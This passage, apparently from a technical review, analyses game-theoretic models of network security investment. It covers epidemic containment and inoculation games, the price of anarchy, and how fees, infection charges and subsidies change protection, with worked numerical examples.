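Trajanovski and colleagues also study their SIS game on a network of two groups, where each node links to every node in the other group and to none in its own. The Amsterdam Internet Exchange has this shape, they point out, because each of its locations connects to two central switches. If m nodes in one group and n in the other are unprotected, each of the m nodes has a long-run probability of infection of

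(τ²mn − 1)/(τm(τn + 1))

provided τ²mn is above 1. Otherwise the infection dies out. Swapping m and n gives the probability for the other group.

The infection needs both groups to spread, so the cheapest way to eliminate it is to protect most of one group and none of the other. Suppose each group has 50 nodes, with τ = 0.06, C = 0.4 and H = 1. Protecting 45 nodes in one group eliminates the infection at a cost of 18. At equilibrium, only 39 nodes buy protection, all of them in one group. The other 11 nodes in that group are infected 37 per cent of the time, and the 50 unprotected nodes in the other group are infected 20 per cent of the time. The total cost is about 29.5, or 1.64 times the optimum.

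Either group can end up buying the protection, so there are two equilibria. Other cases have more. Trajanovski and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and a very low price, which has five equilibria, each with between 9 and 14 protected nodes. They find that the two groups usually have similar numbers of unprotected nodes, but this applies only when both groups contain some buyers.

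The paper describes the selfish cost as often twice the optimal cost. It bases this on a proof that an upper limit for the price of anarchy is always above 2, but the true ratio can be lower than that limit. The limit assumes that every node bears a cost of about C. In the example with two groups of 50, the limit is 2.25, well above the true ratio of 1.64, because each node in the unprotected group bears a cost of only 0.2.

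Groups of unequal size do worse. With groups of 80 and 20 and the same values of τ, C and H, 14 nodes in the small group buy protection at equilibrium, although 17 would eliminate the infection. The total cost is about 16.6 instead of 6.8, a ratio of 2.4. Trajanovski and colleagues found the same pattern in their own calculations, as well as a higher price of anarchy for two groups than for a fully linked network of the same size.

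### The epidemic containment game

Few networks are regular enough for a formula like this. *Equilibria in Epidemic Containment Games* (Saha, Adiga and Vullikanti, 2014) proposed a simpler game that works on any network. It uses the epidemic threshold, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. An infection dies out quickly in a cluster of unprotected nodes if the cluster's largest eigenvalue is below T, the recovery rate divided by the infection rate (1/τ in SIS model notation). If the eigenvalue is above T, the infection is likely to last a long time.

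In the *epidemic containment game*, a protected node pays C. An unprotected node bears a fixed cost, which is below C if the infection dies out in its cluster and above C if it persists. Any node in a cluster with a lasting infection therefore prefers to buy protection, so the infection dies out at every equilibrium. A protected node keeps paying only if dropping its protection would bring the infection back. The equilibria are thus the sets of protected nodes that contain the infection but would fail to if any one node dropped its protection. The smallest such set is the social optimum, so the best equilibrium is always optimal.

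By contrast, the infection can survive selfish choices in Trajanovski and colleagues' game on a fully linked network, because the first node to drop its protection at the optimum may face a risk that costs it less than C. In the containment game, that node's cost jumps above C as soon as the infection can persist. This jump makes the game easier to analyse but exaggerates the danger just above the threshold, where few nodes are infected at any moment, so the optimum is probably less stable than the game implies.

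The worst equilibrium can still be very expensive. The largest eigenvalue of a star is the square root of its number of outer nodes, which is 9.95 for 99 outer nodes. If T is 2.5, protecting the hub is enough to contain the infection. But if outer nodes buy protection instead, 93 of them must do so to bring the eigenvalue below 2.5, and none of the 93 can then safely drop out. The price of anarchy is roughly 93 if the cost of a short-lived infection is negligible.

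Saha and colleagues estimated the best and worst equilibria on seven networks, five of them taken from data. They found the best by considering the nodes with the most links first, and the worst by considering those with the fewest links first. One of the seven was a map of 10,670 linked networks that make up part of the internet, and its most connected node had 2,312 links. At T = 20, the smallest containing set has about 19 nodes, according to the curve they fitted to their results. In the worst equilibria, nearly every node buys protection, so the price of anarchy is above 500.

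Saha and colleagues tested on five of the networks the policy these figures suggest, in which a designer protects the hubs and lets the other nodes decide for themselves. It had little effect. The price of anarchy barely changed, and the cost of a randomly chosen equilibrium fell only slightly, until the designer had protected enough hubs to contain the infection even if no other node protected itself. On the star, protecting the single hub is enough.

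### Which nodes protect first

In the inoculation game, the hub of a 100-node star has no more reason than an outer node to buy protection first, because all the nodes are in the same cluster and face the same risk. Well-connected nodes have a stronger reason to buy it first when a node's risk of infection depends on its own neighbours.

Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues study a version in which the virus travels only one link from where it starts, in *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games*. Without protection, a node with u unprotected neighbours is infected with probability (u + 1)/n, so it buys protection if u + 1 is more than Cn/L. On the star with L = 100 and C = 5, if nobody has protection, the hub's expected loss is 100 and an outer node's is only 2. The hub buys protection and the outer nodes never do, so the only equilibrium is the optimum.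 In general, if all nodes face the same costs and are equally likely to be the starting point, the price of anarchy in this version is at most Δ + 1.

Kumar and colleagues also ran simulations in which the price of protection varied from node to node. On a network of 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs, when the virus could travel only one link, the nodes that bought protection tended to have many links. The equilibria then cost at most 1.3 times the optimum, compared with about seven times when the virus could travel any distance. They found these equilibria by letting nodes revise their choices in turn, which may have missed equilibria that cost more.

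The SIS games fall between these two versions. A node with more links is generally infected more of the time. In Omić's game of recovery rates, the price at which such a node is certain to buy some protection is also lower relative to its restoring cost. In the containment game, Saha and colleagues found that protected nodes tended to have more links than unprotected ones, even when the nodes were considered in random order. A designer can therefore expect hubs to be among the early buyers when infection spreads slowly or over short distances, but not when it spreads through the whole network.

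### The difficulty of finding equilibria and optima

For a small or regular network, an analyst can work out the price of anarchy by hand. For a large irregular one, an equilibrium is often easy to find, but the optimum is hard to find. In the containment game, the analyst can start with every node protected and go through them one at a time, removing protection wherever the infection would still die out. This always ends at an equilibrium, although its total cost may be high. In the inoculation game, the analyst can reach an equilibrium by letting nodes switch one at a time whenever they gain by it. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, the number of steps grew in proportion to the size of the network.

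An equilibrium may not exist if the virus can travel more than one link but only a limited number. Kumar and colleagues give an example with nine nodes and a limit of two links, in which three of the nodes, A, B and C, each want protection only if the virus could reach them from more than seven starting points. If only A has protection, C buys it too, and A then gives it up. B then buys protection and C gives it up. A then buys it again and B gives it up, so only A has protection and the cycle repeats. Deciding whether a given network has an equilibrium in this version is *NP-complete*, so an efficient general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution.

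Finding the optimum is NP-complete in the containment game and in all of Kumar and colleagues' versions of the inoculation game. For the containment game, Saha and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a cost within 36 per cent of the optimum unless P = NP. Kumar and colleagues' approximation method for the inoculation game finds a solution that costs at most a constant multiple of log n times the optimum, and in their simulations it did much better than that guarantee.

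An analyst who can't find the optimum can still find a lower bound on the price of anarchy. The optimal cost is at most the cost of any protection plan, so if some plan has a tenth of the cost of a known equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at least 10.

### Predicting equilibria with a neural network

A designer who wants to know how a price change or a new link would affect protection may have to solve the game again for each change. In August 2026, Nowrouzi and colleagues introduced BRAID, a neural network that predicts the equilibrium directly from the links between nodes and the nodes' costs.

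In the simplest of these games, if a node's cost per unit of effort is c, its best effort is 1/c minus the weighted total of its neighbours' efforts, or zero if that is negative. For example, if two nodes both have c = 1 and each gets half the benefit of the other's effort, both choose an effort of 2/3, whereas each would choose 1 if it were alone.

The usual way to find the equilibrium is to start from a guess and repeatedly move each node's effort part of the way towards its best response until the efforts stop changing. BRAID imitates this process with a fixed number of rounds, between 12 and 20 depending on the size of the network. In each round, every node combines information from its neighbours and updates its own state, using rules learned from solved games.

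Nowrouzi and colleagues tested BRAID on networks of 3, 30, 50, 100 and 200 nodes and on three types of game: the simple game above, one in which each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, and one in which a neighbour's effort was a poorer substitute for a node's own. For each size and type, they generated 10,000 solved games and kept 1,500 for testing.

| What BRAID predicted | Simple game and rising-cost game | Imperfect-substitutes game |
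|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium efforts | error below 0.5% | error below 2% |
| Effect of a small change in a node's cost | 2–5% | 4–7% |
| Effect of a small change in a link's strength | 11–16% | 12–31% |

Errors did not grow much with the size of the network. In one set of games with 50 nodes, BRAID's prediction was within 5 per cent of the true effort for 98 per cent of nodes. On the same processor, BRAID was between 5.5 and 34 times as fast as the usual method. The gain was smallest on the largest networks timed, which had 100 nodes.

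The larger errors for link strengths matter to a designer who is choosing which connections to weaken. BRAID's accuracy on networks with hubs is unknown, because all the test networks were random, with the same chance of a link between every pair of nodes. Nowrouzi and colleagues trained a separate model for each network size. They also chose costs and link strengths so that nearly every node made some effort at equilibrium, which excludes the complete free riding of the star's outer nodes. In the games they checked, the usual method reached the same equilibrium from every starting point, so the tests don't show whether BRAID can handle a network with both a good and a bad equilibrium.

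## Checking whether there is too little protection, too much, or more than one outcome

A fee on the unprotected helps only if nodes buy too little protection. If they already buy too much, the fee adds to the waste. If the network is stuck in the worse of two equilibria, a temporary fee may be enough. Before setting any penalty, a designer has to find out how one node's protection affects the others, which depends largely on what the protection blocks.

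### Direct and passed-on infection

In the two-player game based on airline baggage, protection stops only direct harm, and the choices are strategic complements. Protection is worth 200 to a player whose partner is protected but only 180 to one whose partner is not. At the earlier price of 210, neither player buys it. At 190, each player does best to buy it only if the other does.

| A player's own expected cost at a price of 190 | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
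|---|---|---|
| Player protects | 190 | 290 |
| Player does not protect | 200 | 280 |

If both players are protected, neither gains by dropping protection, and if both are unprotected, neither gains by buying it alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but the pair's total cost is 380 in one and 560 in the other. A player who is unsure what the partner will do should buy protection if the partner is more likely than not to buy it, so either outcome can occur just because both players expect it.

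A fee above 10 would move the pair out of the bad equilibrium. The designer could then abolish the fee, because a player whose partner is protected saves 10 by staying protected. But at a price of 210, both players would drop their protection as soon as the fee ended.

If protection also stops harm from the partner, the choices are strategic substitutes. At any price between 200 and 280, exactly one player buys, which also gives the pair their lowest total cost. At a price of 300, neither buys and their total cost is 560, although protecting one of them would reduce it to 500.

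*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a general test for whether nodes' protection choices are complements or substitutes. Let h(s) be the amount by which protection lowers a node's probability of loss when a share s of the network is protected. If h rises with s, choices are complements, and if it falls, they are substitutes. Protection by others makes everyone safer in either case, but h rises only if the risk falls faster for protected nodes than for unprotected ones.

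### Strong and weak protection in a large network

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, work out both cases for a large random network whose nodes have λ links on average. An unprotected node suffers direct infection with probability p and catches the infection from each infected neighbour with probability q. For a protected node, these probabilities are p′ and q′. There is a single outbreak, and each infected node loses L. The share of nodes infected, y, then satisfies

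y = 1 − s(1 − p′)e^(−λq′y) − (1 − s)(1 − p)e^(−λqy)

An unprotected node has on average λqy neighbours that would infect it, and e^(−λqy) is the probability that it has none. Multiplying by 1 − p gives the probability that it also escapes direct infection. The other term does the same for protected nodes. The equation becomes exact as the network grows, because a sparse random network has few short loops, so it looks like a tree around any one node.

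*Strong protection* stops all infection, so p′ and q′ are zero. Its value to a node is L times the risk of infection without it. That risk falls as more nodes buy protection, so there is only one equilibrium. With the figures from the two-player game (p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and a loss of 1,000), ten links per node and a price of 300, about 55 per cent of nodes buy protection and 13 per cent become infected. At the optimum, 76 per cent would buy it and 6 per cent would become infected. The average cost would be 287 instead of 300, so the price of anarchy is about 1.05. At any price below 200, every node buys protection because of the direct risk alone.

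*Weak protection* lowers the direct risk but leaves q′ equal to q. If it removes the direct risk completely, its value is Lp·e^(−λqy), which rises as more nodes buy it and y falls. In the same network, it is worth 118 to a node when no other node has it and 200 when every other node does. At any price in between, there are two equilibria. At a price of 150, one equilibrium has every node buying protection and paying 150. In the other, no node buys it, 53 per cent become infected and each node expects to lose 528, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

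The network has a *tipping point* between these two equilibria. At a price of 150, buying protection is worthwhile for a node only once about 75 per cent of the nodes are protected. If a designer gets more than that share to buy, the rest will follow on their own. Above a price of 200, however, no node buys protection even if all the others have it, so only a lasting incentive can keep the network protected.

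Tipping is much harder when the infection is more contagious. If q is 0.5 instead of 0.1, even 1 per cent of nodes left unprotected can start an outbreak that reaches nearly all of a large network, so protection is worth almost nothing until practically every node has it.

Many products fall between the two extremes. Lelarge and Bolot vary q′ in a network with ten links per node, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, and find that better protection can reduce the number of buyers. Solving their equations for a loss of 1,000 and a price of 200 gives the following results.

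| Chance of a protected node catching the infection from an infected neighbour | Share of nodes that buy | Expected cost per node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 255 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 224 |
| 0 | 79% | 200 |

When protection works poorly, nearly every node has to buy it to keep the infection down. As protection improves, some nodes can stop buying it and rely on the others. Every node is still better off, so a fall in the number of buyers after an improvement isn't by itself a reason for a penalty.

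Imperfect protection can also produce a tipping point. At a price of 400 and with q′ = 0.10, there is one equilibrium with no protection, where the expected cost per node is 993, and another with 97 per cent protection, where it is 543. A designer needs to persuade only about a quarter of the nodes to protect themselves before the rest follow. Lelarge shows that choices in such a network can be complements when few nodes are protected and substitutes when many are, so an analyst has to apply the test at the current level of protection.

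### Which nodes buy protection

The models above treat a node's number of links as a matter of chance. Leduc and Momot (2017), in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*, let each node know how many links it has, though not who its neighbours are linked to. They distinguish three kinds of protection:

- *Total protection* lowers both direct and passed-on risk. Their examples are vaccination and antivirus software with a firewall.
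- *Self protection* lowers only direct risk. Examples are baggage screening at the first airport, and two-factor authentication, which keeps a thief out of an email account but does not stop its owner from opening an infected attachment from a friend.
- *Networked-risk protection* lowers only passed-on risk. Condoms, for instance, prevent sexual transmission of HIV but not infection from a contaminated syringe in a hospital.

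The term "self-protection" is easy to misread because papers define it differently. Lelarge and Bolot use it for any safeguard a node buys for itself, including one that gives complete protection, whereas Leduc and Momot use it only for a safeguard that covers direct risk alone.

If a node has d links and each neighbour infects it with probability t, its passed-on risk is Q = 1 − (1 − t)ᵈ. If the safeguard works perfectly against the risks it covers, total protection is worth L(p + (1 − p)Q), self protection is worth Lp(1 − Q), and networked-risk protection is worth L(1 − p)Q. The table gives these values for p = 0.2, t = 0.05 and a loss L of 1,000.

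| Value of protection to a node | 2 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| Total protection | 278 | 713 |
| Self protection | 181 | 72 |
| Networked-risk protection | 78 | 513 |

With total or networked-risk protection, only nodes with more than a certain number of links therefore buy protection. Leduc and Momot consider this pattern fairly satisfactory because well-connected nodes are the most likely to spread an infection, although nodes still buy too little overall. With self protection, the hubs instead go without because their neighbours would probably infect them anyway, and the nodes that do buy are those whose protection helps others least. A designer has most reason to worry about the hubs in this case.

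Leduc and Momot prove that total and networked-risk protection each have a single equilibrium, whereas self protection can have several. When there are several, no node is worse off in an equilibrium with more protection than in one with less. The proof of a single equilibrium holds only if the price is fixed or rises with demand, as it might for a scarce vaccine. It does not apply if the product gets cheaper as more nodes buy it, even for total protection.

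### When some nodes protect too much

Lelarge proves that in his model selfish nodes always buy less protection than a planner would choose, whether their choices are complements or substitutes. But his nodes differ only in how much they stand to lose, so the model cannot show protection ending up in the wrong part of a network.

In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) argue that some nodes on uneven networks can protect too much. In their model, each node chooses its probability x of being immune, at a cost c(x). The infection starts at a random node and spreads as in the inoculation game. If R is the probability that the infection reaches a given node, that node's risk of infection is (1 − x)R, and it buys protection until the marginal cost, c′(x), equals R. A planner would also count the infections that the node would pass on, and would buy protection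 until c′(x) = R + E, where E is the expected number of those infections.

Each node therefore protects itself too little, *given what the others do*. But when one node protects itself too little, R rises for others, and they respond by protecting themselves more. Some may end up with more protection than the planner would give them, and their response can be so large that the whole network has fewer infections than at the optimum.

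Their example is a star with one hub and four outer nodes. (As printed, it is not quite an equilibrium, because an outer node would gain by cutting its immunity from 1 to about 0.45.) The argument does work on the same star if protection is a yes-or-no choice at a price of 300 and infection costs 1,000:

- If the four outer nodes are protected and the hub is not, the hub is infected only when the attack starts there, so it expects to lose 200 and does not buy. An outer node that dropped its protection would expect to lose 400, so it keeps paying. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of 1,400 and 0.2 expected infections.
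- If only the hub is protected, each outer node expects to lose 200. This is also an equilibrium, and it is the social optimum, with a total cost of 1,100 and 0.8 expected infections.

The first equilibrium has a quarter of the infections but costs 300 more, so a low infection rate does not prove that a network has the right amount of protection. In that equilibrium, a fee on unprotected nodes would change nothing if it were below 100 and would do harm if it were above 100, because the hub would then buy protection too. All five nodes would pay 300 each, or 1,500 in total, and the fee would keep the outer nodes from dropping protection they no longer needed.

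Acemoglu and colleagues also establish when this cannot happen. Their main condition is that c′(x)(1 − x) rises with x, which means that extra protection gets more expensive quickly enough. Since a node chooses x so that c′(x) = R, this expression is also its own probability of infection. The condition therefore ensures that a node facing more risk buys more protection, but not so much that it ends up safer than before. If it holds, expected infections at equilibrium are at least as high as at the optimum on three kinds of network:

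- trees, which have no loops
- symmetric networks, in which all nodes occupy equivalent positions
- symmetric groups joined to one another in the shape of a tree.

For large networks that look like trees around most nodes, the result holds with a small error. The five-node star is a tree, but it fails the cost condition because full immunity costs no more per unit than partial immunity. On a symmetric network, any equilibrium in which all nodes make the same choice has too little protection, even if the cost condition fails. But if it fails, there may also be equilibria in which nodes make different choices.

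The published version of *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) adds a case in which protection is so expensive that every node buys only a little. Every node then buys less than it should, and the shortfall is largest at the node that is most often a *gatekeeper*, meaning that an infection has to pass through it to get from one part of the network to another. A selfish node decides how much to buy based on how well gatekeepers shield it, whereas the planner considers how many others that node shields. The node that buys the most protection at equilibrium is therefore not always the one that should buy the most.

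### An attacker who picks targets

So far the infection has started at random. A human attacker may instead look for the weakest target. A node that protects itself then makes an attack on the others more likely, so protection has a negative externality as well as a positive one.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two linked nodes and an attacker who sees how well each is protected. The attacker can favour one target, but aiming more precisely is increasingly costly. With their cost functions, each node would choose a 59 per cent chance of immunity if the attack were random, which is below the optimum of 63 per cent. Against this attacker, each chooses 71 per cent. (The 2013 paper prints 66 per cent, which does not follow from its equations but is also above the optimum.) Each node adds protection to make itself the less attractive target, but because both do so, neither becomes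 less attractive than the other. If aiming is costly enough, the attack is close to random and nodes again protect too little.

This competition can even make a better product harmful. Suppose an attacker strikes one of ten unlinked firms, picking the least protected and choosing at random among ties. A successful attack costs the firm 1,000. With no useful protection on the market, each firm expects to lose 100. Then a product appears that costs 90 and stops half of all attacks. A firm that buys it is safe as long as some other firm hasn't, because the attacker will strike an unprotected firm instead. Buying therefore saves a firm at least 10, whatever the others do. All ten firms buy it, and each then pays 90 and expects to lose 50 to attacks, for a total of 140 instead of the original 100.

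Every firm is worse off than before the product existed, and this would be true unless the product stopped more than 90 per cent of attacks. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. A fee on unprotected firms would only reinforce the wasteful spending on protection. If the attack were random, the same product would be worth only 50 to each firm and none would buy it.

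Choosing the network's links is another way to correct the level of protection. *Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015) analyzes a game in which a designer lays out the network, the nodes decide whether to buy full immunity, and an attacker then strikes where it will do the most damage. Nodes benefit from being connected. In one version, each surviving node gains 1 for every node in its connected group of survivors, itself included, so an intact network of 30 nodes is worth 900.

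For prices between about 2 and 616, the best arrangement for 30 nodes is a star with only the hub protected. The attacker then removes one outer node, and the remaining 29 are worth 841. But selfish nodes will not settle on this arrangement. At a price of 15, any outer node would rather pay than be the victim, so all 30 buy protection. Subtracting the 450 they spend leaves a network value of 900 − 450 = 450.

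Cerdeiro and colleagues show that the way to curb such over-protection is to split the network into two unequal parts and sacrifice the smaller. Suppose the network is split into a star of 23 nodes and a separate group of seven. Destroying the group does damage of 49, whereas removing one outer node from the star does only 45, so the attacker targets the group. Its members would gain too little from surviving to justify paying 15 for protection. The star's outer nodes no longer need protection, so only its hub buys it. The network is then worth 529 − 15 = 514, better than 450, although seven nodes lose everything.

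At a higher price of 40, the problem is too little protection. No node on the star buys it, and the attacker destroys the whole network. Two groups of 15 would limit the damage to half the nodes and leave a value of 225. Cerdeiro and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for a random threat, where over-protection disappears and the designer may have to add links, because nodes buy protection only if they are exposed to enough risk.

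### Telling the cases apart

An analyst can often use a product's specification or infection records to find out what it blocks. If protected nodes catch the infection from their neighbours about as often as unprotected ones do, the product stops only direct infection. Where the records are poor, the analyst can also look at buying patterns. The table lists predictions from the Lelarge and Bolot model and the Leduc and Momot model for a random threat when nothing else changes.

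| What to look at | Protection stops direct and passed-on infection | Protection stops direct infection only |
|---|---|---|
| Demand when more of the others are protected | falls | rises |
| Nodes most likely to buy | those with many links | those with few links |
| Number of buyers when the infection becomes more contagious | rises or stays the same | falls or stays the same |
| Number of buyers when the product improves | falls or stays the same | rises or stays the same |

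None of these signs is decisive alone. Hubs, for instance, may buy more protection only because they have more to lose. If similar networks facing the same price have very different levels of protection, or if protection stays high after a temporary subsidy ends, there may be a second equilibrium. Star networks can have two equilibria even when protection is fully effective, so on an uneven network the analyst also has to look at who is protected.

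An analyst can recognise an attacker who picks targets by checking whether attacks on other nodes increase after one node improves its protection. If the threat is random, those attacks should not change, and infections among that node's neighbours should fall or stay the same.

These signs show how nodes influence one another but not whether total protection is too low. To check that, the analyst has to compare the cost of protecting another node with the losses this would prevent across the whole network, and, for nodes already protected, compare the savings from removing protection with the losses this would add. Checking one node at a time can miss a better plan. In the bad equilibrium of the five-node star, protecting the hub would cost 300 and prevent a loss of 200, while removing protection from one outer node would save 300 and add losses of 600. Each change alone would make the total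 worse, but protecting the hub and removing protection from all four outer nodes would reduce protection costs and losses combined by 300. On a network with hubs, the analyst should therefore also test plans that protect the hubs and remove protection from the nodes around them.

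## Setting a one-time fee, charge or subsidy

On the fully linked network of 101 selfish nodes, only 45 buy protection when 67 should, so the total cost is 40.1 instead of 26.8. The figures for this network are calculated from the model of Trajanovski and colleagues, with τ = 0.03, C = 0.4 and H = 1 as before. A designer can try to close the gap with a fee on unprotected nodes, a charge on infection or a subsidy for protection, each set once and then left unchanged. Total cost excludes payments between nodes and the designer, because one side gains what the other loses.

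### A fee on the unprotected

With a fee F, an unprotected node bears F plus its expected loss Hv(n), so it buys protection whenever Hv(n) is more than C − F. The fee therefore has the same effect on its choice as an equal price cut. With a fee of 0.30, nodes keep buying protection until an unprotected node's expected loss is at most 0.10, compared with 0.40 without the fee. That leaves 38 nodes unprotected, and the total cost is 29.0.

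The fee has to be between about 0.38 and 0.40 to reach the optimum. At the optimum, a protected node would gain 0.38 by dropping its protection, so a smaller fee would not stop it. A fee above 0.40 exceeds the price of protection, so even a node with no risk of infection would buy protection to avoid the fee. All 101 nodes then buy protection, and the total cost of 40.4 is slightly higher than with no fee.

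| What the designer sets | Nodes left unprotected | Total cost | Money the designer collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 40.1 | 0 |
| Fee of 0.10 | 48 | 35.2 | 4.8 |
| Fee of 0.20 | 42 | 31.5 | 8.4 |
| Fee of 0.30 | 38 | 29.0 | 11.4 |
| Fee of 0.39 | 34 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| Fee of 0.41 | 0 | 40.4 | 0 |
| Infection charge that doubles the restoring cost | 42 | 31.5 | 7.9 |
| Infection charge that makes the restoring cost 21 times as high | 34 | 26.8 | 0 |
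| Subsidy of 0.39 | 34 | 26.8 | −26.1 |

A fee that is too low does much less damage than one that is too high, so a designer who is unsure of the right figure should aim low. A fee of 0.30 achieves about five-sixths of the possible saving, while a fee of 0.41 achieves none.

The designer needs to know the price of protection quite precisely, but not how contagious the infection is. A fee of 0.39 leads to the optimum at all five values of τ from 0.0125 to 0.1 in the earlier table, because nodes then buy protection until almost no risk is left, however many buyers that takes. But if the price of protection fell to 0.35 and the fee stayed at 0.39, every node would buy, and the total would be 35.4, against an optimum of about 23.5. Setting the fee at 97 per cent of the current price would avoid this.

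The sudden jump at 0.40 comes partly from the assumption that all nodes pay the same price. If prices were instead spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.50, the right fee would lie between about 0.41 and 0.43. A fee of 0.45 would then make only nine too many nodes buy protection, adding about 4 to the total cost.

The nodes gain nothing from the fee unless the designer gives the money back. At a fee of 0.39, each protected node pays 0.40 and each unprotected node pays 0.39, so together they still pay about 40.1. The saving is the 13.3 that the designer collects. Refunding it equally to all 101 nodes would lower each node's cost to about 0.26 or 0.27. The refund weakens the fee slightly because each unprotected node gets back a 101st of its own payment, but the effective fee of 0.386 is still high enough.

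### A charge on infection

An infection charge is proportional to the time a node spends infected, so it works like a higher restoring cost. If the charge doubles H, nodes buy protection until the probability of infection falls to 0.2, which leaves 42 nodes unprotected and gives a total cost of 31.5. A fee of 0.20 has the same result. In general, matching a fee of F requires multiplying the restoring cost by C/(C − F). The multiple is 4 for a fee of 0.30 and about 20 for the optimum. It rises steeply because the charge acts only through the risk of infection, which has almost disappeared near the optimum.

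An infection charge can't lead too many nodes to buy protection, however high it is, because the infection dies out once only 34 nodes are unprotected. At that point nobody owes anything, and no further node has a reason to buy. A designer who doesn't know the price of protection could therefore set a very high charge and still reach the optimum. At the optimum, the charge also raises no money to give back. But the 34 unprotected nodes get the whole saving and bear no cost, while the other 67 still pay 0.40 each.

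In practice, such a high charge would be hard to use. A node that stayed infected for a whole year would owe nearly 50 times the yearly price of protection, and the charge would do little to deter a node that could not pay it. The charge also gives nodes a reason to hide infections, which the designer has to detect. With the fee, the designer only has to check who has bought protection.

A direct limit on infection has similar effects. *Social interactions and the prophylaxis of SI epidemics on networks* (Bouveret and Mandel, 2021) reports that Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem considered such a limit for their game of recovery rates. On the 101-node network, a rule that no node may be infected more than 10 per cent of the time would leave 38 nodes unprotected, and a limit just under 2 per cent would lead to the optimum. Like the charge, a limit can't lead to too much protection here, because a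 node can comply without buying any once the infection has gone.

A limit on how often nodes may be infected makes each node answerable for its neighbours' choices. In the two-node game of recovery rates at a price of 0.8, each node was infected three-quarters of the time and had a cost of 0.95. If a rule required both to be infected at most half the time, each would recover at a rate of 0.5 and its cost would fall to 0.90. But if one node kept its old rate of 0.25, the other could comply only by recovering at a rate of 0.67, which would raise its cost to 1.03.

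### A subsidy for protection

A subsidy gives nodes the same incentive as a fee of the same size, but the designer pays it. A subsidy of 0.39 leads to the optimum and costs the designer 26.1. Two-thirds of this money buys no extra protection, since 45 of the 67 nodes that receive it would have been protected anyway. Above 0.40, the designer would pay nodes more than the price of protection, and all 101 would buy it.

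If the designer funds the 26.1 subsidy through an equal levy on all 101 nodes, each node bears the same cost as it would under a fee of 0.39 refunded equally to all nodes. The only difference is whether the designer must enforce a fee on unprotected nodes or a levy on every node.

Subsidizing only some nodes can leave the total number of protected nodes unchanged. Suppose the designer pays the full price of protection for 30 chosen nodes. The risk to everyone else falls, so enough other nodes stop buying protection that the total stays at 45. Making protection compulsory for those 30 would have the same result. Either policy increases the total only if it covers more than 45 nodes, and it must cover 67 to reach the optimum.

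*Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) finds the same weakness in vaccination programmes. When more people inside a programme get vaccinated, people outside it have less reason to. A growing outbreak also makes people protect themselves without any subsidy, so a government that acts late may pay for vaccinations that people would have bought anyway.

### Why voluntary protection stops short of eradication

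Geoffard and Philipson (1995), in *Disease Eradication*, argued that people would never all buy a perfectly effective vaccine at a positive price, because the last buyer would gain nothing from it. Bauch and Earn made the same argument in 2004. Eradicating a disease does not require vaccinating everyone, but voluntary demand tends to run out before vaccination reaches the level needed.

Philipson shows why with a model in which newborn children keep replacing people who die. The number of newborns vaccinated depends on the vaccine's price and on how common the disease is. If catching the disease costs 1,000 and the vaccine costs 10, nobody buys the vaccine once the risk of catching the disease is below 1 per cent. As the disease nears extinction, the risk falls below that level and vaccination stops. Unvaccinated children then build up until each infected person infects more than one other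 on average, and the disease comes back.

A lower price delays this point but doesn't remove it, so it comes whether one firm or many sell the vaccine. A single seller has a reason to keep the price high, since eradication would end its market. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* applies the same argument to the vaccine's own risk, which stays the same as the disease becomes rare. In principle, people would then stop vaccinating even against a disease as deadly as smallpox. When Philipson wrote, about forty vaccines were on the market, and only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target.

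The argument applies strictly only where one person is a negligible part of the whole. On the 101-node network, the first node to drop out at the optimum faces a 2 per cent risk of infection, which keeps it protected if infection is costly enough. A high infection charge or a subsidy of 0.39 can therefore eliminate the infection there. On a network with ten times as many nodes and a tenth of the value of τ, the same node would face a risk of only 0.2 per cent. The subsidy would then have to cover 99.5 per cent of the price, or the infection charge would have to multiply the restoring cost by about 200.

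The shortfall in voluntary protection depends on how costly infection is relative to protection. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* (Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe et al., 2018) models a disease with an extremely high fatality rate and finds that selfish vaccination falls only negligibly short of the level needed. It concludes that public education could make up the difference. By contrast, *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak* finds that the best selfish choice is not to vaccinate if infection costs less than 2.5 times as much as the vaccine. Even when infection costs more, voluntary vaccination does not substantially reduce cases in that model, and the study recommends compulsory vaccination for people at risk.

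Philipson adds that eradication may not be in the interest of the people who would have to pay for it. Eventually, vaccinating more people costs them more than they gain from preventing the last few cases. Later generations would gain from never needing the vaccine, but they can't help pay for eradication.

### Fees set to each node's externality

Economists usually advise charging for the harm that a choice does to others. On the 101-node network, a flat fee set this way would be far too high. At the selfish outcome, the last node to go unprotected adds 0.62 to the others' expected losses. If the designer charged every unprotected node 0.62, all 101 would buy protection and the total cost would be 40.4.

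A fixed charge goes wrong because it stays the same when the harm changes. The designer could instead charge each unprotected node for the extra losses it causes others, given how many nodes are currently unprotected. When 35 nodes are unprotected, each adds about 0.67 to the others' losses and would owe that much on top of its own expected loss of 0.02. The total exceeds the 0.40 price of protection, so one of them buys it. The remaining 34 cause each other no extra losses and owe nothing, so the nodes settle at the optimum. To set this charge, the designer must know how the infection spreads but not the price of protection.

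On an uneven network, the right payment also differs from node to node. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) study games in which each node chooses how much protection to buy and benefits from what certain others buy. One of their examples is a star, in which a central hub is linked to every outer node. Suppose there are four outer nodes, and each of the five nodes expects to lose 1,000 if nobody buys protection. Each unit of protection costs 100 and cuts the expected loss of the buyer and each of its neighbours by 63 per cent.

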